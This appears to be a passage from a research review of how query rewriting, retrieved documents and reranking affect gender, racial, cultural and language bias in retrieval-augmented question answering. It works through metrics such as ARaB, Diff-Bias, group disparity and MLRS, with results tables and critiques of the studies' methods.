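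| Collection | No expansion | Ordinary expansion | Bias-aware expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Gov2 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| ClueWeb09 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ClueWeb12 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Ordinary expansion had no consistent effect on average. It raised the score noticeably only on Gov2, and the Boolean version of ARaB fell slightly on all four collections, so the "women" example, though real, is not typical.

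The bias-aware version lowered the bias score on every collection without a significant change in search quality. The effect varied by query, and on ClueWeb09 bias fell for 57% of queries and rose for 25%. Bigdeli and colleagues also found reductions of 24% to 43% with a separate tool that counts references to men and women. Both measures count gendered words, so the second result is weaker confirmation than it seems.

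In one example, ordinary expansion added "black" and "women" to the query "history of physicians in America". The bias-aware version removed "women", kept "black" and added "African". This improves the gender score, but the score does not measure race, and the query now leans further towards one racial group.

### Choosing the least biased rewrite

In *Refairmulate*, Le, Seyedsalehi and colleagues built a large set of rewritten queries with less gender bias than the originals. They started with the MS MARCO training queries and used a BERT classifier, which was up to 86% accurate, to remove queries with gendered content, such as "men's workout routines", and keep those without it, such as "top-paying engineering jobs".

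Next, they retrieved the top passages for each query and gave them to a small model trained to write questions that a passage might answer. These questions became the candidate rewrites. A filter removed candidates whose meaning seemed too far from the original. The researchers then ran every remaining candidate through BM25 and measured its relevance score, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, and its ARaB. The final choice depended on

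total = gain in relevance + reduction in bias

(The paper adds the change in bias instead of subtracting it, which would reward more biased rewrites and is presumably a misprint.)

Suppose the original query finds a relevant passage at rank 4 and has an ARaB of 0.30. Candidate A finds one at rank 2 and has an ARaB of 0.10, so its total is 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. Candidate B finds one at rank 1 but has an ARaB of 0.35, so its total is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. B has the higher total, but the researchers exclude any candidate that increases bias, so they choose A.

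The largest of Le and colleagues' three sets has 321,604 pairs of original and rewritten queries. Average ARaB, in a version that counts gendered words, fell from 0.113 for the originals to 0.019 for the rewrites, and the average relevance score rose from 0.109 to 0.626. But they selected the rewrites for low bias and high relevance, so both improvements were guaranteed. Even if rewriting were as likely to raise bias as to lower it, at least one of ten independent candidates would be less biased than the original 99.9% of the time. The result shows that less biased rewrites exist for many queries, but not that an ordinary rewriter, which writes one version without checking its bias, would produce them.

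Le and colleagues also report three comparisons that depend less on this selection. When they ran a sample of the queries through four other search models, bias still fell, but by at most 48.5%, compared with 83% for BM25 on the largest set. Some of the benefit therefore carries over to models that were not used in the selection.

For 76,289 queries, an earlier dataset had rewrites selected for relevance alone. Those rewrites reduced ARaB from 0.355 to 0.192, and the bias-aware rewrites reduced it to 0.059. Selecting for relevance may have helped, but these queries started with unusually high scores, which almost any change of wording would tend to bring closer to the average.

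Finally, Le and colleagues trained a BERT model to pick a rewrite from its wording, without running the search first, which is closer to how a real system would work. On the 1,765 neutral queries from Rekabsaz and Schedl's 2020 study, its choices reduced the term-frequency ARaB by an average of 60%. Relevance improved for 33% of the queries and fell for 15%. However, the results for those queries were already unusually skewed, so the same drift towards the average could explain part of the reduction in ARaB. A comparison with randomly chosen rewrites would show how much, but Le and colleagues do not report one.

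In one example, "How long does it take for marigolds to grow from seed" became "how fast will marigold seeds germinate indoors", and its measured gender bias fell by 100%, though it is hard to see what stereotype this removed. The rewrite also changes the question, since germination is only the start of growth and the user did not mention growing the seeds indoors. All the data is in English, and Le and colleagues warn that the results may not hold in other languages or regions.

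### When a lower bias score only means more noise

Goyal and colleagues tested ordinary rewriting, but not for social bias. They studied four other biases in retrievers: toward short documents, words that exactly match the question, answers near the beginning, and repeated names. For each bias, they used 200 pairs of English documents, and both documents in a pair contained the answer. In one pair, both documents named the television series that an episode belonged to, but one was a single sentence and the other also described the plot.

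For each pair they subtracted one document's retrieval score from the other's to get a difference, δ. They then computed the t-statistic, which measures how clearly the average difference stands out from the variation between pairs:

t = average δ / (standard deviation of δ / √N)

With 200 pairs, an average difference of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the t-statistic is about 7.1. If rewriting doubles the standard deviation without changing the average, t falls to about 3.5, so the apparent bias halves even though the retriever still prefers the same documents by the same amount on average.

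The table averages the size of t over six retrievers and the four preferences. The last column gives the share of 250 harder pairs in which the retriever CoCoDR scored the right document higher. Each pair has a short, repetitive document without the answer and a longer one that contains it.

| Query | Average t | Significant preferences, out of 24 | Right document preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 8.72 | 21 | 2.0% |
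| Simple rewriting | 4.02 | 13 | 3.6% |
| HyDE | 6.95 | 20 | 20.0% |
| Query2Doc | 6.15 | 16 | 18.0% |

Simple rewriting reduced t the most but hardly helped on the harder pairs. To find out why, Goyal and colleagues measured how strongly retrieval scores correlated with each feature, such as document length. After simple rewriting, the correlation with length fell by 10%, but the correlation with repetition roughly doubled and the correlation with the answer's position more than quadrupled, from a low base of 0.11. They conclude that simple rewriting lowered t largely by making the scores more variable.

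HyDE and Query2Doc weakened the correlations with length and literal matching, which may explain their better results on the harder pairs. But CoCoDR still chose the wrong document at least 80% of the time, and two other retrievers did worse. Training the model on the source document before it wrote its passage raised the best result to 26%, but a real search system does not know in advance which document has the answer.

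This evidence does not show whether rewriting changes gender, racial or cultural bias, but it does bear on how to measure such a change. Noise would not shrink ARaB in the same way, because ARaB does not divide by the variation. Its average can still fall misleadingly, because male and female leans cancel out across queries. A study of rewriting should therefore report the spread across queries as well as the average, and check whether gendered words still affect a passage's score.

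### Bias in what users type

Users can introduce bias before any rewriting. In *Show me a "Male Nurse"!* (2023), Kopeinik, Mara and colleagues showed people in the UK short search results about topics such as childcare and careers, and asked them to write a query that would bring each result to the top. Some results, such as one about how men become chief executives, matched a gender stereotype, and others reversed it.

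In the main comparison, 214 people in the UK mentioned gender in 86% of queries for results that reversed a stereotype and 43% of queries for results that matched one, apparently because they took the stereotyped gender for granted. The gap was smaller in an earlier test with 224 people in the US (81% and 62%). The researchers chose the eight documents with the largest gaps in that test for the main study, so the UK figures probably overstate the general size of the effect.

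Mentioning gender can also be a sensible way to search. If "nurse" returns mostly pages about women, someone looking for a page about men has to add "male". Kopeinik and colleagues considered whether they were measuring search skill instead of bias, but found that people less confident in their searching were slightly more likely to mention gender in cases that reversed a stereotype, which is weak evidence against that explanation.

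*Patterns of gender-specializing query reformulation* (Raj, Craswell and colleagues, 2023) used a year of Bing logs to study 4.7 million cases in which someone repeated a query with a gender word added. The added word referred to women in 54% of cases and to men in 46%. Some users corrected an imbalance in the results, for example by adding "women's" when a search for basketball scores returned mostly men's games, while others reinforced it by adding "men's". There was almost no correlation between the gender a query already suggested and the one people added.

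The revisions usually worked. When users clicked on a result after a revision, 62% of the time it had not been on the first page for the original search. But the revised searches gave less exposure to general medical sites such as the Mayo Clinic's, and more to sites aimed at one gender.

Even these logs don't isolate the user's contribution, because 13% of the revisions came from clicking a suggestion at the top of the page. Users' searches can also influence the rewriter. Le and colleagues note that some datasets for training rewriters come from search logs and treat the last query in a session as the best version of the earlier ones. A rewriter trained this way could learn to add "men's" to every search for basketball scores. To separate a rewriter's bias from a user's, researchers need to run the same user query with and without rewriting.

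### Letting the user choose

Rewriting a query without telling the user could work against some users, who want results about one gender or one country. *A Case Study of Balanced Query Recommendation on Wikipedia* (Mishra and Soundarajan, 2025) instead suggests alternative queries that the user can accept or ignore. Its system, BalancedQR, finds words related to the query and has Google's Gemini combine them into candidates. It searches a collection of English Wikipedia articles with each candidate and scores the results on similarity to the original results, difference in gender, and difference in geography. It drops a candidate only if another is at least as good on all three measures and better on one.

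The main example is the query "politics". Only one of the top 20 articles, a biography of the male political scientist David Easton, had a gender label. Two had a geographical label, both for Northern America. The candidate rewrite "liberal politicians debate" returned articles about seven men and five women. "Religion and culture influence politics" returned articles on Indonesia and Cameroon, among other places.

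The gender score for "liberal politicians debate" was 0.248, on a scale where 0 means the same gender mix as the original results and 1 means no overlap. The score measures how much the mix differs from the original, not how balanced it is. Since the original results included one man and no women, a candidate query that returned equal numbers of men and women would score 0.31, and one that returned only women would score 1. If the original results were already balanced, the system would reward candidates for making them less balanced.

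The geographical example has a problem, because it reaches Asia and Africa by adding "religion" and "culture" and leaves plain "politics" to North America. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* reports a similar pattern, in which models use the word "traditional" far more for non-Western cultures. A suggestion that names the country would be more useful to someone who wants to read about elections in Bangladesh. Mishra and Soundarajan discuss only this query in detail, and they have not yet tested whether users find the suggestions useful.

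### The missing multilingual test

No published study appears to have measured whether query rewriting adds social or cultural bias in a multilingual question-answering system. *No Free Lunch* (2024) argues that RAG makes language models less fair, even for vigilant users, but its claim is about RAG as a whole, not query rewriting.

Recent multilingual work addresses related questions. *CocoonBench* (2026) tests whether search agents stay within one language when they receive a question in Chinese, English or another form. *MARS* (2026) describes an agent that chooses which language edition of Wikipedia to search and translates names during the search. Its choices could introduce bias, but its purpose is to find evidence. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) varied the language of a question and the user's location, and found that language models used less local and less diverse news than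 search engines did. This is a cultural difference in a finished system, and the study's design does not show whether query rewriting caused it.

A direct test of query rewriting would start with questions that native speakers write in several languages and that don't state a gender, place or culture. The system would search with each question as written, then with a paraphrase, an expansion and an invented passage. The retriever and the collection would stay the same. Researchers would also search each language edition separately, so that they don't mistake a change in the mix of languages for a change in bias.

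For social bias, the collection should contain equally relevant passages about comparable men and women, matched in the way Field and colleagues matched biographies. Let M and W be the shares of the relevant passages about men and about women that reach the top ten. The effect of rewriting is then

effect = (M − W) after rewriting − (M − W) before rewriting

If the shares are 60% and 55% before rewriting and 65% and 50% after it, rewriting has widened the gap from 5 points to 15. Conversations would need a separate version of this comparison, with follow-up questions whose pronouns could refer to either of two people.

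The test could measure cultural bias with the local and Western names that Naous and colleagues collected for nine Asian languages. They counted only North America and Europe as Western, so researchers would have to add names from places such as Australia.

Native speakers would also mark every gender, place or custom that a rewrite added or removed. Deleting an added word and searching again would show whether that word caused the change in the search results. Because a model can rewrite the same question differently, the researchers should collect several rewrites per question and report on all of them, not just the best.

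## How retrieved documents change the bias of answers

Rewriting and ranking determine which passages reach the generator, but the user usually reads only the answer. The generator may ignore a biased passage, repeat it, or fill a gap in it with an association from pretraining. Researchers have tested which of these happens by comparing accuracy on questions about different groups of people, planting stereotyped text in the collection, and asking questions with two correct answers to see which one the system gives.

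### Early comparisons of accuracy

Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy*, checked whether systems answered questions about some groups of people less accurately than others. They tested the BERT-based systems of the time on four English test sets. They used software to link each question to the people it involved, and took those people's gender, nationality and profession from Wikidata.

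The test sets were themselves skewed. Of the questions about people in Natural Questions, 76% involved men, 28% involved women (some involved both) and 59% involved Americans. In SQuAD, another of the four, only 5% involved women. Gor and colleagues point out that multilingual test sets are often translations of English ones, so they inherit the skew.

On Natural Questions, the system correctly answered 82% of the questions about women, 71% of those about men, and 24% of those that involved both, though there were only 38 of these. After the researchers adjusted for profession and for features that make a question easy, neither gender had a significant effect by itself. Nationality had no significant effect in any of the four sets.

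Gor and colleagues warn that finding no evidence of bias does not prove there is none. The women in Natural Questions are mostly entertainers, so the high score is a poor guide to accuracy on questions about women scientists. Accuracy also cannot detect a system that answers correctly when the text contains the answer but relies on a stereotype when it doesn't.

### BBQ and Diff-Bias

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, *BBQ* (2021), tests for this problem with 58,492 English questions. The questions come from handwritten templates, each based on a stereotype documented elsewhere.

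In one item, a board meeting starts late because a man and a woman have not arrived, and the model must answer whether the secretary was the man, the woman or "unknown". The correct answer is "unknown" because the text does not say who the secretary was. The stereotyped answer is "the woman". A clarified version adds that the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking notes. The correct answer is then "the man", so a model that always answers "unknown" gets it wrong.

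Diff-Bias measures how far the answers to unclear questions lean towards the stereotype:

Diff-Bias = (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all unclear questions

Suppose a model answers 100 unclear questions. It correctly chooses "unknown" 70 times, follows the stereotype 22 times and goes against it 8 times. Its accuracy is 0.70 and its Diff-Bias is (22 − 8)/100 = 0.14. For clarified questions, Diff-Bias is the accuracy when the correct answer fits the stereotype minus the accuracy when it doesn't. If those accuracies are 90% and 80%, Diff-Bias is 0.10. Published scores are usually multiplied by 100, as are those below.

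On unclear questions, the score depends on both how often a model guesses and how lopsided its guesses are. If the model in the example guessed twice as often, giving 44 stereotyped answers and 16 counter-stereotyped ones, its Diff-Bias would double to 0.28, even though its guesses would be no more lopsided. A model that often guesses wrongly can also score near zero if its guesses split about evenly between the two directions. Base Llama 3 8B scored −1.24 on gender questions but got only 26% of the unclear ones right. Diff-Bias therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy.

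### Sixteen generators and a collection of stereotypes

*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, EACL, March 2026) used BBQ to test RAG with 16 generators. The document collection contained 64,142 sentences from nine bias datasets, with each sentence treated as one document. Of these, 28,538 concerned religion, 22,041 gender, 10,293 race and 3,270 age. The datasets pair stereotypes with anti-stereotypes, so "women don't know how to drive" has a counterpart about men. The researchers could therefore let a system search only the stereotyped sentences, only the anti-stereotyped ones, or all of them.

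These documents are very different from Wikipedia articles. In one example, the question was whether a boy or a girl performed poorly in a maths class. Without retrieval, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct correctly answered that there was not enough information. When the search returned "Girls are better at reading and boys are better at math", the model chose the girl. Encyclopedias seldom make such statements, so the study shows how easily openly prejudiced text can change a generator's answers, but not how often a system that searches Wikipedia gives stereotyped ones.

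The prompt was also unusual in describing the documents as "social impressions" and warning that they might contain stereotypes. An ordinary RAG prompt presents passages as evidence, which might give them more influence on the answers.

The system retrieved ten documents for each question. The table gives Diff-Bias on unclear English gender questions for seven of the generators.

| Generator | No documents | Stereotyped | All | Anti-stereotyped |
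|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.65 | 14.68 | 6.80 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −2.83 | 6.30 | 0.69 | −10.47 |
| LLM-jp 13B | 17.96 | 23.02 | 3.08 | 6.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 10.02 | 24.01 | 15.43 | 10.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | −0.45 | 12.21 | 5.80 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 7.24 | 4.81 |

Stereotyped documents raised the bias score of all 16 generators, and for ten of them the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, which had almost no gender bias by this measure without retrieval, went from −0.45 to 12.21. Its accuracy on unclear questions fell from 98% to 86%. It gave the stereotyped answer about 13% of the time and the opposite answer less than 1% of the time.

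Zhang and colleagues state that anti-stereotyped documents reduced bias in every model, but their figures show small increases in three, including Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct and o4-mini. Stereotyped and anti-stereotyped documents both made the Qwen model more likely to guess, and its accuracy fell even further with the anti-stereotyped ones, to 84%. Its bias score was still low, at 0.79, because its wrong answers were split almost evenly between the stereotype and its opposite.

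Using a larger model to generate answers only partly protects against bias from retrieved documents. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) found that retrieval often made answers less fair in models with up to about eight billion parameters, but openly stereotyped documents clearly affected a model nine times that size. All these models are much less capable than current ones, which may be less affected by such documents.

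Zhang and colleagues also compared three retrievers (BM25, Contriever and one using OpenAI's embeddings) on the full collection with five generators. Diff-Bias rose in 13 of the 15 combinations of retriever and generator, but only one rise clearly exceeded the margin of error (GPT-3.5 with BM25, from 5.16 to 17.41). BM25 returned the smallest share of stereotyped documents, 46% compared with 59% for Contriever, yet it produced the highest Diff-Bias for four of the five generators. The share of stereotyped documents in the results is therefore an imperfect guide to how much they bias the answers.

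With a single retriever, lowering the proportion of stereotyped documents in the collection from 100% to zero in four steps reduced the score of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct at every step, from 24.0 to 10.2. The final score was about the same as the model's score without retrieval.

### Results by type of bias and by language

The next table gives average Diff-Bias on unclear questions. The English rows are averages over six generators and the other rows over five, so comparing figures within a row is safer than comparing them between languages.

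| Questions | No documents | Stereotyped | All | Anti-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, gender | 3.6 | 14.0 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| English, race | 4.2 | 13.6 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| English, religion | 10.0 | 15.1 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| English, age | 28.9 | 29.0 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
| Chinese, gender | 9.0 | 31.8 | 11.4 | −8.3 |
| Chinese, race | 1.8 | 8.1 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Chinese, religion | 1.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 | −1.7 |
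| Chinese, age | 15.7 | 20.8 | 14.3 | −0.3 |
| Japanese, gender | 1.5 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| Japanese, age | 24.6 | 23.8 | 17.4 | 5.9 |

Stereotyped documents more than tripled the average score for race in English. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-3.5's score rose from 10.0 to 25.0, while Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct's rose only from 0.3 to 2.5, although its gender score had changed by almost 13 points.

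Stereotyped documents did not noticeably increase age bias, although Zhang and colleagues say they amplified all four types of bias. The average for age barely changed in English and fell slightly in Japanese. The models already had a strong age bias without retrieval, which may have left little room for an increase. Anti-stereotyped documents cut age bias by more than half.

The documents mattered much less on clarified questions. For gender, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct's score went from 1.19 to −0.50 when the model received stereotyped documents. A generator that has the relevant facts mostly uses them. The risk of bias is therefore greatest when a search finds no passage that answers the question, which is more likely for people about whom little has been written.

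For Chinese and Japanese, the researchers used versions of BBQ that other teams had adapted to each culture. The Japanese version has no race or religion questions. Native speakers checked 100 machine-translated documents in each language and rated 90% of the Chinese and 79% of the Japanese translations as fully faithful. Gender pronouns were lost in 16% of the Japanese translations, which may have made relevant documents harder to find.

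The documents' content also matched the questions poorly. Christians were the target group in 81.5% of the clarified Chinese questions about religion, but only about 9% of the stereotyped documents were about them. The Chinese and Japanese results therefore show that English-language stereotypes can still influence a generator after translation. Chinese or Japanese writers' own prejudices might have a different effect.

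Bias can also spread from one category to another. Zhang and colleagues asked English questions about nationality, disability, physical appearance and sexual orientation, none of which the collection covered. On nationality, GPT-3.5's score rose from 17.8 to 24.1, and about two-thirds of the documents retrieved for those questions were about race. But on sexual orientation, the score of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct stayed at 5.2.

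### Attempts to reduce the effect

Adding examples of unbiased answers to the prompt did not reliably reduce bias. When the retrieved documents contained stereotypes, the examples raised GPT-3.5's gender bias score from 14.5 to 25.2. Having a model write a neutral summary of the documents before the generator read them worked better. It lowered the scores of all four generators tested. GPT-3.5's score fell to 6.4, while Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct's fell only from 24.0 to 18.3.

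Zhang and colleagues favour another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to prefer the less biased one. It lowered the bias score of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct both without documents (from 10.0 to 6.3) and with stereotyped ones (from 24.0 to 21.7). But the increase caused by the documents grew slightly, from about 14 points to about 15. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the increase shrank from 9.0 points to 6.6. DPO made both models less biased without documents, but it did not consistently reduce the effect of stereotyped ones.

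### Bias from a collection without stereotypes

In *No Free Lunch*, Hu and colleagues tested whether removing stereotyped documents from the collection reduces bias in answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models. They turned 80% of their BBQ questions into documents and tested the models on the rest. Fair documents combined a clarified question with its correct answer, while unfair ones combined an unclear question with a stereotyped answer.

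Making 20% of the documents unfair was enough to produce biased answers, and higher proportions generally made the bias worse. Removing unfair documents about only the best-known categories of bias was not enough to prevent it. GPT-4o's answers to questions involving race became more biased when the collection had no unfair documents about race but still had some about nationality or sexual orientation.

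Even when every document was fair, most categories showed more bias than without retrieval, including age, gender and socioeconomic status in the GPT models. Hu and colleagues attribute this to greater confidence, because models given the documents answered "I do not know" less often. As in the worked example above, a model that guesses more often can get a higher bias score even if its guesses are no more stereotyped.

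The filtered documents may have led the model to guess in a way that ordinary text would not. Each paired a question much like the test questions with a definite answer, and none showed a case in which "unknown" was correct, so the model could have followed them as examples of picking someone. The experiment shows that removing stereotypes is not enough to prevent bias, but not whether encyclopedia articles would have the same effect.

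### Tests with Wikipedia articles

BBQ is hard to adapt to a real search because a retriever may not return the text that a question was written for, and the question then no longer tests what it was meant to test. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues point this out in *A Dataset Generation Method for Bias Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They propose instead a collection of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia biographies, each labelled with the person's gender, and questions about occupations for which either a man or a woman could be a correct answer.

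Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, adapted an English Wikipedia dataset, the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track. Its 48 topics come from WikiProjects, groups of editors who look after a subject. Each question names a topic and two items, and asks which is relevant. The possible answers are either item, both, neither, or "insufficient information to decide". The items are a man and a woman in one version of the test, and a European and a non-European item in the other. The system searched the first 100 words of each Wikipedia article and usually gave five documents to Llama 3 8B Instruct.

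The results are easiest to interpret when only one item is relevant. The table shows how often the model chose it.

| Relevant item | Without retrieval | With simple retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | 48.5% | 44.2% |
| The man | 47.9% | 48.0% |
| The non-European item | 48.7% | 38.2% |
| The European item | 36.6% | 46.1% |

Wu and colleagues found that retrieval from English Wikipedia opened a gap of about four points between men and women. The effect on geography was larger: without retrieval, the model did 12 points better when the relevant item was non-European than when it was European, but with retrieval it did 8 points worse. Retrieval improved results for European items and worsened them for others. The study did not match the items for fame or article length, so the results do not show whether the retriever, the articles or the generator caused the reversal.

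When neither item was relevant, retrieval made the model much less likely to answer "neither". In the gender test, the share of cases where it correctly did so fell from 52% without retrieval to 22% with it. The BBQ studies found a similar pattern, but the documents here were real encyclopedia text. Among answers that wrongly chose one person, the share choosing the woman rose from 53% to 58%, so retrieval did not always favour men.

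When both people are relevant, one can measure group disparity (GD), which is

GD = share of answers naming only the man − share of answers naming only the woman

A positive GD means the system favours men. Wu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their published signs are reversed. They count only answers that are at least partly correct. Without retrieval, 22.2% of these answers named only the man and 20.7% only the woman, so GD was 0.015. With simple retrieval, it was 0.022. More elaborate RAG methods favoured men in some cases and women in others, by at most 0.024, and the most accurate method was not the fairest.

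The order of the documents had a much larger effect. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced two retrieved documents with the correct articles about the man and the woman. GD was 0.133 when the man's article came first and 0.009 when the woman's did. If only the order mattered, these scores would be equal in size and opposite in sign, so the generator seems to have had some bias towards men, which putting the woman's article first almost cancelled. A reranker can therefore affect an answer without removing any relevant articles.

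### Disparities that cancel out

Averages over many subjects can hide disparities. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Park, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports GD separately for nine topics, also taken from WikiProjects. The main test used RoMQA, an English dataset of questions with several correct answers. Each test question offered a man and a woman who were both correct answers, and only the response "both" counted as right. The researchers calculated GD over all answers.

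A system can favour men on some topics and women on others, and these scores cancel in a simple average, as they do in ARaB. The researchers therefore averaged the absolute values:

mean absolute GD = (1/T) × (|GD₁| + |GD₂| + … + |GD_T|)

T is the number of topics. The paper's first figure shows the difference with five of the nine. The last column gives the results after a correction to the reranker.

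| Topic | GD before | GD after |
|---|---|---|
| Actors and filmmakers | +0.0211 | +0.0165 |
| Netherlands | +0.0194 | −0.0051 |
| Literature | +0.0024 | +0.0010 |
| Sociology | −0.0092 | −0.0019 |
| Human rights | −0.0356 | +0.0104 |
| Simple mean | −0.0004 | +0.0042 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.0175 | 0.0070 |

The correction reduced the average gap, measured by the mean absolute value, from 1.75 to 0.7 percentage points. The simple mean is misleading here because it makes the original system look almost perfectly fair and the corrected one look worse.

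The disparities in these five topics cancel out unusually well. Across all nine topics, the simple mean was −0.0064 and the mean absolute value was 0.0169. But pooling all the answers instead of averaging the topics hides the disparity again, because the system named only the man in 9.3% of answers and only the woman in 9.2%.

The gaps are small, and the largest come from few questions. The widest gap, −0.0409 for Southeast Asia, was based on 21 questions, and the one for human rights was based on 15. The researchers excluded seven of 16 candidate topics because the favoured gender differed between two halves of the data. Even among the nine topics they kept, the favoured gender could depend on the dataset. For sociology questions, the results favoured women by 0.9 points in RoMQA and men by 4.0 points in the TREC data.

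### Correcting the answers through the reranker

Park and colleagues reduced the disparities by training a separate version of the reranker for each topic, leaving the retriever and generator unchanged. For every training question, the retriever finds 30 documents, and the generator answers five times from each document alone. On actors and filmmakers, where the system favoured men, the reranker is trained to rank a document that leads to the woman's name in four of five answers above one that always leads to the man's. On human rights questions, it is trained to favour documents that lead to the man's name.

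The reranker then learns from pairs of documents by minimising

loss = −log σ(s₁ − s₂) + (λ/2) × [(s₁ − s₁⁰)² + (s₂ − s₂⁰)²]

The preferred document's score is s₁ and the other's is s₂, and s₁⁰ and s₂⁰ are their scores before training. The function σ converts the difference s₁ − s₂ into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the first part of the loss is 0.69. If the preferred document leads by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the first part of the loss is 0.13. The second part penalises large changes from the original scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

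Over all nine topics, the mean absolute GD fell by 51%, from 0.0169 to 0.0083, while accuracy stayed at about 55%. On the TREC data, the mean absolute GD fell by 40%, although the training pairs came only from RoMQA. A single reranker for all the topics did not help, because it followed the direction that most of them needed. The method worked less well with other generators, reducing the disparity by 33% for Llama 3 70B and 31% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

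A developer using this method has to choose the topics in advance and measure which gender the system favours on each. The reranker also learns to prefer documents that lead the generator to give a particular name, and these may not contain the best evidence. Even after the correction, about 45% of answers failed to name both people.

### Why fairer retrieval may not be enough

Correcting the search results alone, instead of using the generator's answers to train a reranker, may not remove the bias. Park and colleagues checked how often each person's Wikipedia article was among the five documents that the generator read. In RoMQA, the woman's article was there more often than the man's for eight of the nine topics, yet the system favoured men on four. For actors and filmmakers, the generator read the woman's article 92.9% of the time and the man's 91.2%, but it named only the man more often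 than only the woman.

They also tried balancing the top five documents by gender. This raised the mean absolute GD to 0.0193 on RoMQA but lowered it from 0.0156 to 0.0112 on the TREC data. In RoMQA, balancing may mostly have swapped in documents about people other than the two candidates. In the TREC data, it may have replaced articles that were not about people, giving the generator more useful text. A ranking that scores well on a measure such as ARaB can still lead to biased answers, so researchers need to measure bias in both the ranking and the answers.

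All the Wikipedia-based results are for English. In a multilingual system, the article about the man might be in English and the one about the woman in Korean. If the system then named only the man, GD could not show whether the system had favoured his gender or the language of his article.

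## Whether retrieval systems favour documents in English

Several studies report that multilingual search systems favour documents in English, but many of these studies used questions asked by English speakers, which the English Wikipedia answers best. In tests that offer the same text in every language, the systems clearly favour documents in the language of the question. This query-language preference favours English only when the question is in English.

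### Training a retriever on English

Lawrie, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Approaches to Multilingual Information Retrieval*, found that XLM-R favoured English documents after they fine-tuned it on the English questions and passages of MS MARCO. They used the model to search documents in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. If a query had 80 relevant documents across all the languages, for example, they checked what share of each language's relevant documents appeared in the top 80 results.

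They also compared the scores of relevant English documents with those of relevant documents in each other language. After English-only training, the scores differed significantly for 15% to 30% of queries, depending on the language. With every other method they tried, the figure was at most 12%.

Lawrie and colleagues attributed the bias to the training data and reduced it by training on machine translations of the same passages, with several languages in each batch. But all their queries were in English, so their results don't show whether the systems preferred English or the language of the query. Newer retrievers are also trained on many more languages.

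### Translating documents to see whether they move up

If a document rises in the ranking after translation, the retriever was probably responding to its language. Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, turned this idea into a measure called MultiLingualRankShift (MLRS). A retriever first produces a ranked list of documents in several languages. A translation model then translates every document that is not in the query's language into that language, and the system ranks the documents again. The score for a query is

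MLRS = 100 × Σ max(old rank − new rank, 0) / Σ (old rank − 1)

where both sums cover only the translated documents. The denominator is the total number of places they could have risen.

Suppose a Korean query returns five documents, and those at ranks 2, 4 and 5 are not in Korean. After translation they move to ranks 1, 2 and 5, so they rise by 1, 2 and 0 places, a total of 3. They could have risen by at most 1, 3 and 4 places, a total of 8. The MLRS is 100 × 3/8, or 37.5.

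Park and Lee used about 2,700 MKQA questions in eight languages and searched Wikipedia with the retriever BGE-M3. They also translated the documents into languages other than the query's to see which language helped most. The table gives some of their scores with BGE-M3 also used to rerank the results. The last two columns come from a smaller test that used a better translator, GPT-4o mini, on 100 queries and the top ten documents.

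| Query language | Into query language | Into English | Into query language, better translator | Into English, better translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 41.2 | 43.5 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Chinese | 45.0 | 45.3 | 47.4 | 46.7 |
| French | 43.2 | 47.2 | 47.4 | 50.8 |
| Spanish | 40.8 | 46.9 | 46.0 | 50.7 |

In the main test, translating documents into English raised their ranking more than translating them into the query's language did, for all seven non-English query languages. Park and Lee concluded that retrievers prefer both English and the language of the query. But using a better translator reversed the result for Korean and Chinese, so part of the apparent preference for English probably came from retrievers ranking badly translated documents lower.

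MLRS counts only upward moves, so random changes in rank also add to the score. A random reordering of a long list would score about 33. Translations into Korean scored between 33 and 36 for queries in the other seven languages, which is not evidence of even a weak preference for Korean.

### Which languages rerankers choose

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) examined reranking, the next stage of the pipeline. It used the same MKQA questions in 13 languages and searched all 13 Wikipedia editions together. BGE-M3 retrieved 50 passages per question, and a reranker chose five for the generator. With the BGE reranker, English and the question's own language supplied 60% to 70% of the chosen passages (the paper gives both figures).

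The best passages might have been in those languages, so this does not show that the reranker chose badly. To check, Wang and colleagues sorted the 50 candidates by language, took up to five from each language, and had the generator answer the question from each group separately. They then kept the best answer, scoring answers by character 3-gram recall, the percentage of three-character sequences in the reference answer that also appear in the system's answer.

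| Generator | BGE reranker's choice | Best language group |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.9 | 63.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.7 | 61.3 |

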